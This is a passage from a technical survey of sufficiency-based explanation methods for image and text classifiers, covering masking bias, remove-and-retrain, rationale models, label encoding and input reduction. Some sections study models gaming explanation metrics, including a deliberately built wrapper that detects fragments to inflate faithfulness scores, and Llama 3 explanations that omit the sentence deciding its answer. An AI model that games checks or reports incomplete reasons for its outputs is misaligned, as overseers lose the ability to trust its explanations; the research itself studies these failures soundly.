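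The reply is correct about sufficiency itself, because baseline sufficiency is a claim about the output on one particular fragment, so distribution shift cannot make it false. We still need separate evidence that the model relied on the same features in the full input. If the label stays the same whether the other words are masked, deleted or replaced with random words, it is unlikely to be caused by a quirk of one method. Removal tests also help, because they usually stay closer to real inputs. For a five-word subset of a 200-word review, the sufficiency test masks 195 words and the removal test masks five. But if other words carry the same evidence, the removal test may show no change even though the model used those five words.

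### Image classifiers that need 5% of the pixels

The fullest test of these questions is in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), by Carter, Jain and colleagues, some of whom had earlier proposed sufficient input subsets. They trained three types of network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and ships. For each image, they masked pixels in the order set by the first step of the sufficient input subsets algorithm until only 5% remained, about 51 of the 1,024 pixels.

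The networks classified these fragments almost as accurately as the full images, and were on average 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more confident in the predicted class. On fragments made of random pixels, they scored about 10%, the same as a network that gives every image the same label.

Four people then tried to classify fragments of 100 images that the networks had classified correctly and confidently. When shown 5% of the pixels, they were right 19.2% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for people shown full images. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network confidently classifies an image from parts that mean nothing to a person. Text classifiers can also stay confident when researchers delete words until only nonsense is left.

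The response to these fragments might have been a quirk of one network. To check, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the fragments alone and tested them on fragments of unseen images. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Network type | Trained and tested on full images | Trained on full images, tested on chosen 5% | Trained and tested on chosen 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
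|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52 | 92.48 | 92.49 | 50.25 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17 | 94.76 | 94.96 | 51.27 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 | 93.27 | 92.60 | 53.66 |

The fragments therefore contain patterns that hold across the dataset. Even a network trained on randomly chosen pixels from each image could classify about half of the images correctly, so the photographs contain much redundant information.

Fragments of larger photographs gave similar results. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.14% of the image to reach 90% confidence in its label. The sufficient pixels in a picture of a pizza lay mainly on the edge of the plate and the table, and those in a picture of a traffic light lay in the sky. New networks trained on 10% of each image's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy on matching fragments, compared with about 77% for the original network on full images.

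### Who chose the pixels

The success of the new networks is weaker evidence about the photographs than it first appears, because a previously trained network chose the pixels in both training and test images to support its own predicted label. The positions of those pixels could therefore reveal the label even if their values carried little information. This is a form of encoding, a problem better known from models trained to select their own rationales.

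The supplementary results of Carter and colleagues give some reason to suspect it. New ResNet20 networks trained on pixels chosen by a ResNet18 reached 94.88% accuracy, compared with the 92.52% that ResNet20 networks achieve on full images. New ResNet18 networks trained on pixels chosen by a ResNet20 reached 92.53%, compared with their usual 95.17%. In both cases, the accuracy was close to that of the type of network that chose the pixels.

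Carter and colleagues take these results to mean that the fragments contain valid signals that any type of network can use. But the choice of which 5% of a picture to keep can add information about what the ResNet18 predicted, even though removing the rest cannot add information about what the picture shows. The selection may also make learning easier by removing distracting pixels. Training a network on the positions alone, with every kept pixel set to the same value, would help separate these explanations.

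Networks already trained on full images classified one another's fragments poorly. One ResNet18 classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained identically from different starting weights, reached 25.8% on the same fragments, a VGG16 27.5% and a ResNet20 29.2%. These three results are above the 10% accuracy on random pixels, so the networks had some signals in common. But most of what made a fragment sufficient was specific to one network, as one would expect if training does little to determine how a network responds to fragments.

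It is still uncertain what the original networks relied on in full images. They keep their accuracy on the selected pixels partly because the procedure searched for pixels that would preserve their predictions. A faster version of the search found different sufficient pixels for CIFAR-10, more of them near the edges. Carter and colleagues regard both sets as valid, and both are sufficient for the predictions, but neither can be the complete account of what a network used.

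Results from the new networks also leave open whether a prediction on a fragment tells us about the whole input. ResNet20 networks trained on chosen fragments classified only 21% of full images correctly, and Carter and colleagues acknowledge that such networks may rely on different features from the original networks.

Some of their findings do connect fragments to behaviour on full images. Sufficient subsets were consistently larger for images that a network classified correctly than for those it got wrong. Differences in confidence cannot explain this, because the networks were less confident in their wrong answers, which should have made those subsets larger. In another experiment, they hid a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing. Sufficient subsets grew, and ResNet20's accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images rose from 69.44% to 75.46%, while its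 accuracy on ordinary images fell to 91.02%. The size of a sufficient subset therefore appears to reflect something about how a network treats whole images, even if the pixels in it do not identify what the network used.

### Retraining on masked inputs

If the problem is that models have never seen masked inputs, one remedy is to train them on some. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An explanation method first scores the importance of the pixels in every image. ROAR then replaces the highest-scoring pixels with an average colour and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. The more accuracy falls, the better the explanation method is supposed to be.

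"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" shows why retraining matters with an experiment that replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images. A ResNet trained on ordinary images was right 76.68% of the time on intact images and 0.5% of the time on the altered ones. New networks trained on altered images reached 63.53%. Much of the information was therefore still there, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from its unfamiliarity with such images.

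Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining has a drawback, because the network tested is no longer the one that produced the explanations. But their artificial example shows how much retraining can matter. They fitted a linear model to inputs of 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the 12 uninformative numbers first. Accuracy soon fell when they didn't retrain the model, but when they did, it held until they began removing the informative numbers. They conclude that testing without retraining makes uninformative numbers look important.

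But their formula also adds a shared random disturbance to the 16 numbers, in different proportions. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative numbers to estimate this disturbance and subtract it from the other four. If the original model did so, it relied on all 16, and the fall in accuracy without retraining correctly reflected this. Retraining produced a model that no longer needed the 12 numbers. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label remains in the data, not which numbers the original model used.

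The shape of the masked region can also reveal the answer. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, but if ROAR removes the highlighted pixels, a new network can predict the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the good explanation gets a bad score.

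They express the problem with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class *C*, the masked image *x*′ and the mask *M*,

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

The left side limits the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third is the information the mask adds once the masked image is known. If the holes have a recognisable colour, the mask can be read from the image, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full. Rong and colleagues therefore fill the holes in a way that makes their outline hard to detect. They found that with such fillings, skipping retraining had little effect on the results.

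An explanation can get a good ROAR score without containing any information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with an example of two coin flips, where the label is the result of the first. One explanation names whichever coin the model uses, while another always names the first coin and so contains no information about the model. Removing the named coin lowers retrained accuracy more for the second explanation, so it gets the better ROAR score.

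Image networks gave similar results. Blurring the importance scores cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. One reason is that blurred scores tend to select solid blocks of pixels. On bird photographs, erasing a random rectangle covering half the picture cut accuracy after retraining to 28%, while erasing the same number of scattered pixels left it at 71%. Researchers who retrain code models on reduced programs must also ask which model they are testing.

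### Allowing only realistic fillings

Another remedy keeps the original model and changes what fills the gaps. Realistic fillings bring the input closer to the training data, but they can also restore the evidence that the test was supposed to hide, as when an image generator redrew a masked smile from the dimples and eyes. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, study a strict version of the idea. It adds a detector π, a second model that outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for all others. A subset *S* is then sufficient if

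for all *z*: π(*x*<sub>*S*</sub>; *z*<sub>*S̄*</sub>) = 1 → *f*(*x*<sub>*S*</sub>; *z*<sub>*S̄*</sub>) = *f*(*x*)

Every filling that the detector accepts must preserve the label. Their example is a decision tree that sorts small images into the digits 0 and 1. Without the detector, a set of pixels might not be sufficient because a filling that looks like a cat makes the tree output "1". The detector restricts the test to fillings that look like one of the two digits.

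The definition removes irrelevant counterexamples, but like other methods that fill in the rest of the input realistically, it can include features in the explanation that the model doesn't use. Suppose every realistic image of a 1 has a dark centre pixel and no realistic image of a 0 does. Fixing a dark centre pixel then guarantees the answer "1" from an accurate decision tree, even if the tree never tests that pixel.

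The detector also makes explanations harder to compute. Amir and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, explaining a model together with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector alone. For a decision tree without a detector, deciding whether a sufficient subset of a given size exists is NP-complete. Adding a neural network as the detector makes the problem complete for Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>, a harder class that also contains the search for robust subsets of neural networks. For a linear classifier, a fast method can solve the problem without a detector, but adding the neural network moves it to the same harder class.

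For a neural network, adding a detector does not change the problem's complexity class, because one larger network can combine the classifier and the detector. The original problem was already in the harder class, though. These are worst-case results, and they assume that a detector exists. Building one can be harder than the classification task itself, and Amir and colleagues accept that a real detector would only approximate the set of realistic inputs. Any mistakes it made would carry over into the explanations.

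### Training the model on fragments

Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on incomplete inputs before explaining its predictions. Their Counterfactual Training adds a masked copy of each input to its training batch, with the same label. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Unlike ROAR, this produces a single model that both makes the predictions and is tested on fragments.

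Training on masked text reduced accuracy on full inputs by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets. To measure how familiar fragments had become to the model, the researchers trained BERT with ten random seeds on SNLI, a task of judging how the meaning of one sentence bears on another, and removed random tokens. Accuracy on masked text was up to 22.9 points higher than with ordinary training. The differences between masking methods almost disappeared, although with 80% of the tokens removed, blocking them still gave 2.23 points higher accuracy than replacing them with zeros.

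The training also made small sufficient subsets harder to find. For each SNLI example, a random search looked for fragments that preserved the model's confidence. Ordinary models were on average 1.54 points more confident on the best fragments than on the full text, while models trained on fragments were 15.38 points less confident. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to how easy it is to find fragments that make a model extremely confident if it was not trained on fragments. If they are right, many short subsets are sufficient for ordinary models partly because of distribution shift. On the other datasets in the comparison, however, the sufficiency scores changed much less.

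This remedy cannot explain a model that is already in use, because the prepared model has different weights and may rely on different words. It also teaches the model to give the original label even when the evidence for it is gone. If "not bad" is labeled positive and masking removes "not", training rewards the model for calling "bad" positive. Bassan and colleagues similarly object that random masking leaves open which features to hide and how many, and may hide critical ones. They instead train a model to output a sufficient subset along with its prediction. Hase and colleagues do not claim that their method removes all influence of the random seed.

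### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues argue that retraining is often unnecessary because much of the bias from masking is superficial. Their method leaves the model's weights alone and applies a simple correction to its output scores *z*:

*R*(*z*) = *Wz* + *b*

They choose the matrix *W* and the vector *b* so that the corrected output on a masked input matches the model's label for the intact input as closely as possible. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, they recommend a separate correction for each level. They tested the method on medical images, on tables of patient data and on medical questions answered by the language model Llama-3.1-8B. It often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. In one type of model, built-in support for missing values made the bias worse on two of the tables.

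Sridhar and colleagues measure bias by comparing how often each label appears with and without masking. A model that labeled masked inputs at random, but in the same proportions as without masking, would show no bias on this measure, so low bias does not show that the model's answers depend on the visible evidence. Sridhar and colleagues also report that the correction did not reduce accuracy, and that on brain scans the features ranked highest by LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, preserved more of the model's confidence after the correction. Some of that improvement is expected, because the correction learns to recover the original label from masked inputs. The resulting explanations also describe the model combined with its correction, although this combination is closer to the original model than a retrained network would be.

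The audio results suggest that such a correction will not always be easy. García-Peguinho and colleagues found one combination of network and filling in which the sideways shift stayed within about eight effective dimensions and kept nearly the same main direction at every level of masking. They consider this the best candidate for correction. Training a second version of the same network on recordings with stretches set to zero reduced the effect of zeros but had little effect on the other two fillings, and the main direction of the shift became less stable. A separate correction for each level of masking might handle that. But with 527 kinds of sound, each full correction would require learning about 278,000 numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that their method can overfit when there are many classes.

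## Models trained to name the subset they use

Training on random fragments prepares a model for missing words, but someone still has to search for the fragment that explains a particular decision. A model can instead be trained to name the subset itself. In the simplest design, one network selects a few words and a second network makes the decision from those words alone. The selected words serve as the explanation, which should be faithful by design because the second network sees nothing else. How far this guarantee extends depends on which of the two networks we want to explain.

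### A selector and a predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on ratings from beer reviews. The selector reads the whole review and decides which words to keep. The predictor receives only those words and outputs a rating. Nobody marks the right words in advance. If *g* is the predictor, *S* the set of kept words and *y* the true rating, training minimises the average of

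(*g*(*x*<sub>*S*</sub>) − *y*)² + λ<sub>1</sub> |*S*| + λ<sub>2</sub> × (number of switches between kept and dropped words)

The first term penalises wrong ratings, the second penalises long rationales, and the third penalises scattered words, which pushes the selector towards whole phrases. The selector outputs probabilities. For each review, training draws a few selections from these probabilities and makes the ones with a low total penalty more likely.

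For ratings of a beer's appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those came from sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance. Choosing words by attention weights instead gave 80.6%. These results show that the rationales are plausible, but the argument that they are faithful is based on the model's design.

The design guarantees that the predictor uses only the rationale, because it receives nothing else. A search on a finished network cannot guarantee this, because such a network usually includes every word in its computation. But the selector reads the whole review before choosing, so a word outside the rationale can still affect the decision by changing which words the selector keeps.

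The guarantee also covers only the predictor, not the selector and predictor together. If a user feeds the rationale back in as a new review, the selector runs again and may keep only part of it, so the rating can change.

Training two networks together is difficult, because the random selections make the learning signal noisy. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid this with a system they call FRESH, which trains its parts separately:

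1. A support model learns to classify full texts. Its attention weights or gradients give each word an importance score.
2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring run of consecutive words. It can be a simple rule or a network that learns to imitate the rule.
3. A predictor learns to classify from the extracted words alone and makes the final decision.

Jain and colleagues report that versions of FRESH classified more accurately than jointly trained systems. They correctly point out that the importance scores need not be faithful to the support model, because the rationale only has to be faithful to the predictor. But part of the original problem remains, because explaining why the system kept these words and not others means explaining the support model, an ordinary network that read the whole text.

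### How a selection can give away the answer

Suppose a selector keeps the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one.

| Review | Label | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|
| the superb film tonight | positive | the – – – |
| the dull film tonight | negative | – – – tonight |

The predictor can learn to be right every time, and it uses only the word it receives, so the guarantee holds. But both reviews contain "the" and "tonight" in the same places, so neither word carries information about the label. The selector made the decision from "superb" or "dull" and passed it on through its choice of word, which is called encoding. Deleting the gaps would not prevent this, because the predictor could still distinguish "the" from "tonight".

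*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes almost the same scheme, and another that highlights a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. The paper also reports signs of the problem in trained models. One reviewer called a beer's appearance "pretty gross" and compared it to swamp water. From this review, a model of the kind Lei and colleagues introduced kept "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and two instances of "no". A selector that first predicted the label and then chose words to match kept only ". looks" and the two instances of "no".

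Joint training can reward this behaviour. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) consider problems in which the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels. They prove that if training penalises the number of kept features, the best solution keeps at most one. One feature is enough because a different feature can signal each label. A length penalty meant to produce readable explanations therefore favours encoding the label in the choice of feature over keeping the actual evidence.

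Their clearest example uses L2X, an earlier method that trains a selector and a predictor together. On images of handwritten digits, it reached 96.0% accuracy when the predictor received only one pixel. The value of one pixel cannot identify a digit that reliably, so the information must have come from the pixel's position.

FRESH's extractor has no incentive to encode a prediction in its choice of words, because it never adapts to the predictor. Encoding is still possible, because the support model's scores depend on the whole text. If the words it favours vary with its own prediction, the new predictor can learn that pattern, as a retrained network can in ROAR.

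### Leaving out the feature that decides what matters

Encoding can also occur when the selected words are relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin is a blood marker of heart damage. If it is abnormal, a heart scan is the most informative test, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use the troponin value to choose between the two images, then pass on only the chosen image and leave troponin out. Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control flow feature because it determines which other features count.

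Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both kinds of case. Let *E*<sub>*S*</sub> be 1 if the selector chooses exactly the subset *S*, and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if, for some of the subsets it selects,

P(*y* | *x*<sub>*S*</sub>, *E*<sub>*S*</sub> = 1) ≠ P(*y* | *x*<sub>*S*</sub>)

The selector's choice of *S* gives information about the label beyond the values in *S*. In the first-and-last-word scheme, a review that begins with "the" is positive half the time, but a review from which the selector kept "the" is always positive.

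One of their examples works like three coin flips, *a*, *b* and *c*. The label copies *a* if *c* is heads and *b* if *c* is tails, but the copy is wrong 10% of the time. A selector reads *c* and then keeps only the coin that the label copies.

| Information available | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| The kept coin, and the fact that the selector chose it | 90% |
| The value of the kept coin alone | 70% |
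| The two coins left out | 50% |

The kept coin is real evidence, but 20 points of the accuracy come from *c*, which the explanation omits. A reader would wrongly conclude that *c* played no part.

### Tests for encoding

Yu and colleagues add a third network that tries to predict the label from the words the selector leaves out. They train the selector to make the predictor more accurate than this third network by a set margin. In the first-and-last-word scheme, the third network would receive "superb film tonight" and predict the label correctly, so training would discourage the selector from using that code. For the review of the cloudy beer, the selector trained this way kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

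The added condition is a form of necessity, so the selection must include redundant evidence. In "superb cast excellent plot", the selector has to keep both praise words, because the opponent could use either one, even if the predictor needs only one. The condition also fails to detect that the selection encodes *c* in the coin example, because the two omitted coins reveal nothing about the label and the opponent can do no better than guess. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR has the same weakness, because it also evaluates an explanation by what remains after removal.

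Jethani and colleagues check the kept features with EVAL-X, a method that trains a separate network to predict the label from randomly masked inputs, with each feature kept half the time. Because this network never trains on the selector's choices, it cannot learn the selector's code. REAL-X uses the same idea to train a selector. Its predictor learns only from random masks, and the selector has to find a few features from which that predictor does well. They compared REAL-X with L2X, a similar method called INVASE, and BASE-X, which resembles REAL-X but trains its two networks jointly. The table shows the results on handwritten digits.

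| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Part of the drop may come from unfamiliar inputs, since random masks keep about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never just one. This hardly matters for L2X, because its single pixel could not have identified the digit anyway. For INVASE and BASE-X, it makes the size of the gap less certain.

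On chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked the four methods by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. In simulated data with a control flow feature, REAL-X always selected that feature, while the other methods selected it 24.3% to 61.5% of the time.

Puli and colleagues nevertheless found that REAL-X encodes when it can keep only one feature. In simulated data, its choices matched the control flow pattern on at least 80% of inputs. In a task using pictures of cats and dogs, where a patch of colour determined which of two animals set the label, it always chose the animal that set the label and omitted the colour. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a selector limited to one feature cannot keep both the control feature and the feature it points to. They show that a strict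 limit on length can bring encoding back even when the predictor is independent.

The coin example shows why EVAL-X does not prevent this. One version of its score is the average log probability that the judge assigns to the true label, so values closer to zero are better. Always keeping *c* scores −0.69, and always keeping *a* scores −0.61. The encoding selector scores −0.44, because the coin it keeps usually matches the label. With two coins allowed, keeping *c* and the coin it points to scores −0.33, the best possible. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but an encoding explanation can still outscore a suboptimal one that does not encode.

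Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × *I*(*E*<sub>*S*</sub>; *y* | *x*<sub>*S*</sub>)

The last term is the mutual information between the selector's choice and the label given the kept values, averaged over the selected subsets. It is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. For the coin-choosing selector it is about 0.10, so with α = 20, the value used in the experiments, its score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5. The scores of the two fixed choices do not change, so they now rank above it. With a large enough α, every non-encoding explanation ranks above any given encoding one. In practice, other networks have to estimate both terms, and Puli and colleagues acknowledge that errors in these estimates can lead to wrong conclusions.

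They also applied the test to the language model Llama 3. Each review described a day with one adjective and a film with another, then ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The prompt asked for the sentiment towards the film and for all the words the model had used to choose it. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 named the adjective that applied to the film but not the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its explanations scored −2.78, well below −0.69, the lowest score an explanation can get here without encoding. The reviews followed an artificial template, so the result does not show how often this happens with ordinary text.

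A good EVAL-X result does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, took a classifier's label for a film review and highlighted the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. They did not use the classifier to measure any word's importance. EVAL-X predicted the true label with 83.7% accuracy from ten such words and 92.4% from 100, compared with the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews.

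Hsia and colleagues conclude that the metric fails to detect encoding. This result does not contradict the proof about optimal scores, because the proof concerns probabilities and the experiment measured accuracy. Words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive, so EVAL-X correctly treated them as predictive of the label, but it cannot show whether the classifier relied on them.

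### Sufficient subset training

Bassan and colleagues propose a different design in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, which they call sufficient subset training. It uses one network instead of two and adds a second pass during training:

1. The network reads the full input and produces a label and a score between 0 and 1 for each feature. Both outputs share the same hidden layers.
2. The features with scores of at least 0.5 form the subset.
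3. The training program replaces all other features, using a fixed value, random values or deliberately damaging ones, depending on the kind of sufficiency wanted.
4. The network reads the resulting fragment and produces a label for it.

For example, if the words of "superb cast excellent plot" get scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the subset is {superb, excellent}, and the second pass reads those two words with MASK tokens in the other positions. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

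*L* = *L*<sub>pred</sub> + λ *L*<sub>faith</sub> + ξ *L*<sub>card</sub>

The prediction loss *L*<sub>pred</sub> is small when the label for the full input is correct. The faithfulness loss *L*<sub>faith</sub> is small when the fragment gets the same label as the full input, whether or not that label is correct. The cardinality loss *L*<sub>card</sub> is the sum of the feature scores, 1.9 in the example, and favours short subsets. Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and tuned ξ.

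A model such as FRESH makes its decision from the subset. Here the decision comes from the full input, and the subset serves only as a check. The network may therefore have used words outside the subset, and the subset may not be sufficient. A user can test sufficiency by running the network again on only the subset. The user could also use the label from that second run as the decision. The network would then have decided from the subset alone, although it would still have read the full text to choose it.

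Bassan and colleagues trained BERT this way on IMDB film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. They compared the results with those of Carter and colleagues' sufficient input subsets algorithm, applied to ordinary BERT models. The last two columns show how often the subset preserved the label when MASK tokens or random tokens replaced the rest of the input.

| Task and method | Share of input kept | Label held with MASK tokens | Label held with random tokens |
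|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, sufficient input subsets | 22.57% | 97.89% | 88.97% |
| IMDB, trained with MASK tokens | 28.96% | 98.05% | 75.7% |
| IMDB, trained with random tokens | 49.7% | 77.7% | 95.67% |
| SNLI, sufficient input subsets | 12.74% | 49.29% | 44.84% |
| SNLI, trained with MASK tokens | 39% | 95.88% | 44.81% |
| SNLI, trained with random tokens | 53.69% | 93.12% | 95.35% |

The extra training reduced accuracy slightly, by 0.89 percentage points on IMDB with MASK tokens and 0.87 with random tokens, and by 0.32 and 0.61 respectively on SNLI.

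The trained networks were also faster, producing a subset in about a thousandth of a second, while the search took 14.9 seconds per review on IMDB. Training with MASK tokens on IMDB took about 9,700 seconds, compared with about 5,000 for ordinary training. The time saved exceeds the extra training time after roughly 320 explanations.

In a second paper, on business process monitoring, Bassan and colleagues applied the same training to a network that predicts the next step in loan applications and support tickets. They report that the network's explanations were sufficient considerably more often than those from Anchors, with no loss of predictive performance.

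### Why the comparison is hard to read

On SNLI, 95.88% of the subsets from a BERT trained on its own fragments were sufficient, compared with 49.29% of those that the search found for an ordinary BERT not trained on fragments. Because the two figures describe different models, the gap may reflect the training, the way the subsets were selected, or both. Separating these effects would require running the search on the specially trained network too.

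The trained network also kept about three times as much of each SNLI input as the search did. A longer subset usually leaves more evidence in place, though with a fixed stand-in it is not always more likely to preserve the label. On IMDB, where the lengths were closer, the two methods' subsets were almost equally sufficient. The search's subsets were shorter there, and the trained network's clear advantage was speed.

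On SNLI, the advantage also disappeared when random tokens filled the gaps. The network trained with MASK tokens then kept its label for 44.81% of subsets, compared with 44.84% for the ordinary model, even though its subsets contained far more words. On IMDB it did worse than the ordinary model. The stability gained by training with MASK tokens therefore did not carry over to random tokens. Training with random tokens carried over well to MASK tokens on SNLI but not on IMDB.

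Some of the subsets chosen by the text networks trained with random tokens may also be partly arbitrary. These networks kept about half of their input, and they used a ξ of only 10<sup>−7</sup>. At that setting, lowering all the scores in a 200-word review from 1 to 0 reduces the total loss by just 0.00002. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues found that the network kept about half of the pixels as ξ approached zero. They suggest that the scores stayed close to their random starting values, so the network settled on an arbitrary half.

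An arbitrary subset could still score well, because the network can reduce the faithfulness loss either by selecting better words or by learning to give the right label from whatever words remain. Hase and colleagues trained on random fragments and achieved a good deal through the second kind of learning alone. Comparing the selected subsets with random subsets of the same length, on the same trained network, would show how much the selection contributes.

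Bassan and colleagues call the share of subsets that preserve the label "faithfulness", but it measures only sufficiency. Sufficiency is also a limited measure of how informative the selected words are. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) measured how the confidence of four language networks changed when only the words that people had marked as reasons remained. In one film review, confidence in the positive label rose when only "the greatest family-oriented" was left, which suggests that the other words had lowered it. They conclude that the sufficiency score largely reflects the effect of the surrounding words. Using rationales with good scores in training did not reliably improve the networks' classification.

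### Whether this training permits encoding

The three loss terms allow the network to encode its label in its choice of words. Suppose it gives a high score only to the first word when it labels a review positive, and only to the last word when it labels one negative. In the second pass, it learns to answer "positive" when only the first word remains and "negative" when only the last one does. All three losses would be low, because the labels for full reviews stay as accurate as before, every fragment gets the same label as its full review, and each subset is one word long. The chosen words would still not explain the label. The faithfulness and cardinality losses together closely resemble the objective that Jethani and colleagues analysed, which rewards predictions from the kept features and penalises the number of features kept.

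The code works only if the network treats fragments differently from full texts. Hsia and colleagues showed how easily this can happen. They wrapped a classifier in a program that detects whether an input is a full review, a part highlighted to explain a label, or the remainder after that part is removed. The program also identifies the label. It sends full reviews to the original classifier, so their predictions do not change. For a highlighted part, it outputs the identified label with 100% confidence, and for a remainder it outputs a different label.

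On film reviews, the wrapper raised the combined sufficiency and comprehensiveness score for randomly highlighted words from −0.05 to 0.77, out of a maximum of 1. LIME's highlights scored 0.37 without it. Hsia and colleagues built the wrapper deliberately, but sufficient subset training can reward a single network for learning something similar, and MASK tokens make fragments easy to recognise.

Sharing layers between the two outputs does not prevent this, because the shared layers can still detect which positions are masked. *FR* (2022) describes a selector and a predictor that share the layers that read the text, and argues that sharing them helps the selector find informative words.

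The published results do not settle whether the text networks encode the label in their choice of words. The networks kept between 29% and 54% of the input, so they did not learn the one-word code, but a longer subset can also reveal the label through which words it contains. We would expect the fall from 95.88% to 44.81% on SNLI if the pattern of MASK tokens carried the answer, since random tokens hide that pattern. We would also expect it if random tokens were unfamiliar or added misleading evidence.

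A more direct test would keep the pattern of masked positions and replace the selected words with words from the same positions in other texts. If the network still gave the original label, the pattern would be revealing that label. Codes that depend on the words would need a different check, such as STRIPE-X with the network's own predictions as the labels.

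## Evidence from text classifiers and language models

Text models often reach the same decision after most of the text is gone. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, demonstrated this with input reduction. The procedure deletes the least important word, then the least important of the words left, and continues for as long as the prediction stays the same. The importance of word *i* is the confidence the model loses without it:

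importance of word *i* = *f*(*x*)<sub>*y*</sub> − *f*(*x*<sub>−*i*</sub>)<sub>*y*</sub>

Here *y* is the original prediction and *x*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the text without word *i*. Because the prediction stays the same at every step, the remaining words are baseline sufficient, with deletion as the masking method. Unlike the sufficient input subsets algorithm, input reduction stops when the prediction first changes, so it can miss shorter sufficient fragments that it would reach by removing more words. Feng and colleagues reduced this risk by following up to five candidate fragments at once.

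One of their tasks was SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages in which each answer is a stretch of the passage. They shortened only the question. In one passage, John Jacob Astor IV invests $100,000 in a lighting system, but Tesla spends the money on his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was shortened to "did", it gave the same answer with 0.91 confidence.

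Reduction shortened the average SQuAD question to 2.27 words. Crowd workers' answers scored 80.58 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer with full questions, and 31.72 with reduced ones. Other workers compared each reduced question with one of the same length made by deleting words at random, and preferred each kind almost equally often.

### Two readings of the leftover words

The model may ignore most of the question, in which case "did" is an absurd but faithful explanation, like the source tag on the horse photographs. Feng and colleagues argue instead that networks are overconfident on "rubbish examples", meaning inputs that belong to no class, because training never teaches them to be unsure about such inputs. If so, the confident answer to "did" shows how the model behaves on rubbish examples but little about how it handled the original question.

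They tested a remedy based on the second reading. Starting from the trained model, they continued training with an extra term that rewards uncertainty on reduced texts *x̃*:

Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*) + λ Σ *H*(*f*(*y* | *x̃*))

The entropy *H* is largest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers.

| Task | Average words left before training | Average words left after training | Change in accuracy on full inputs (points) |
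|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | +0.62 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | +0.01 |
| Questions about pictures | 2.30 | 2.87 | −0.07 |

This training only partly fixed the problem, and it does not show which interpretation is right. A model that had ignored most of the question might have started to use more of it, while a model that already used the whole question might just have become less confident on fragments. Either change would lengthen the reduced questions without affecting accuracy much.

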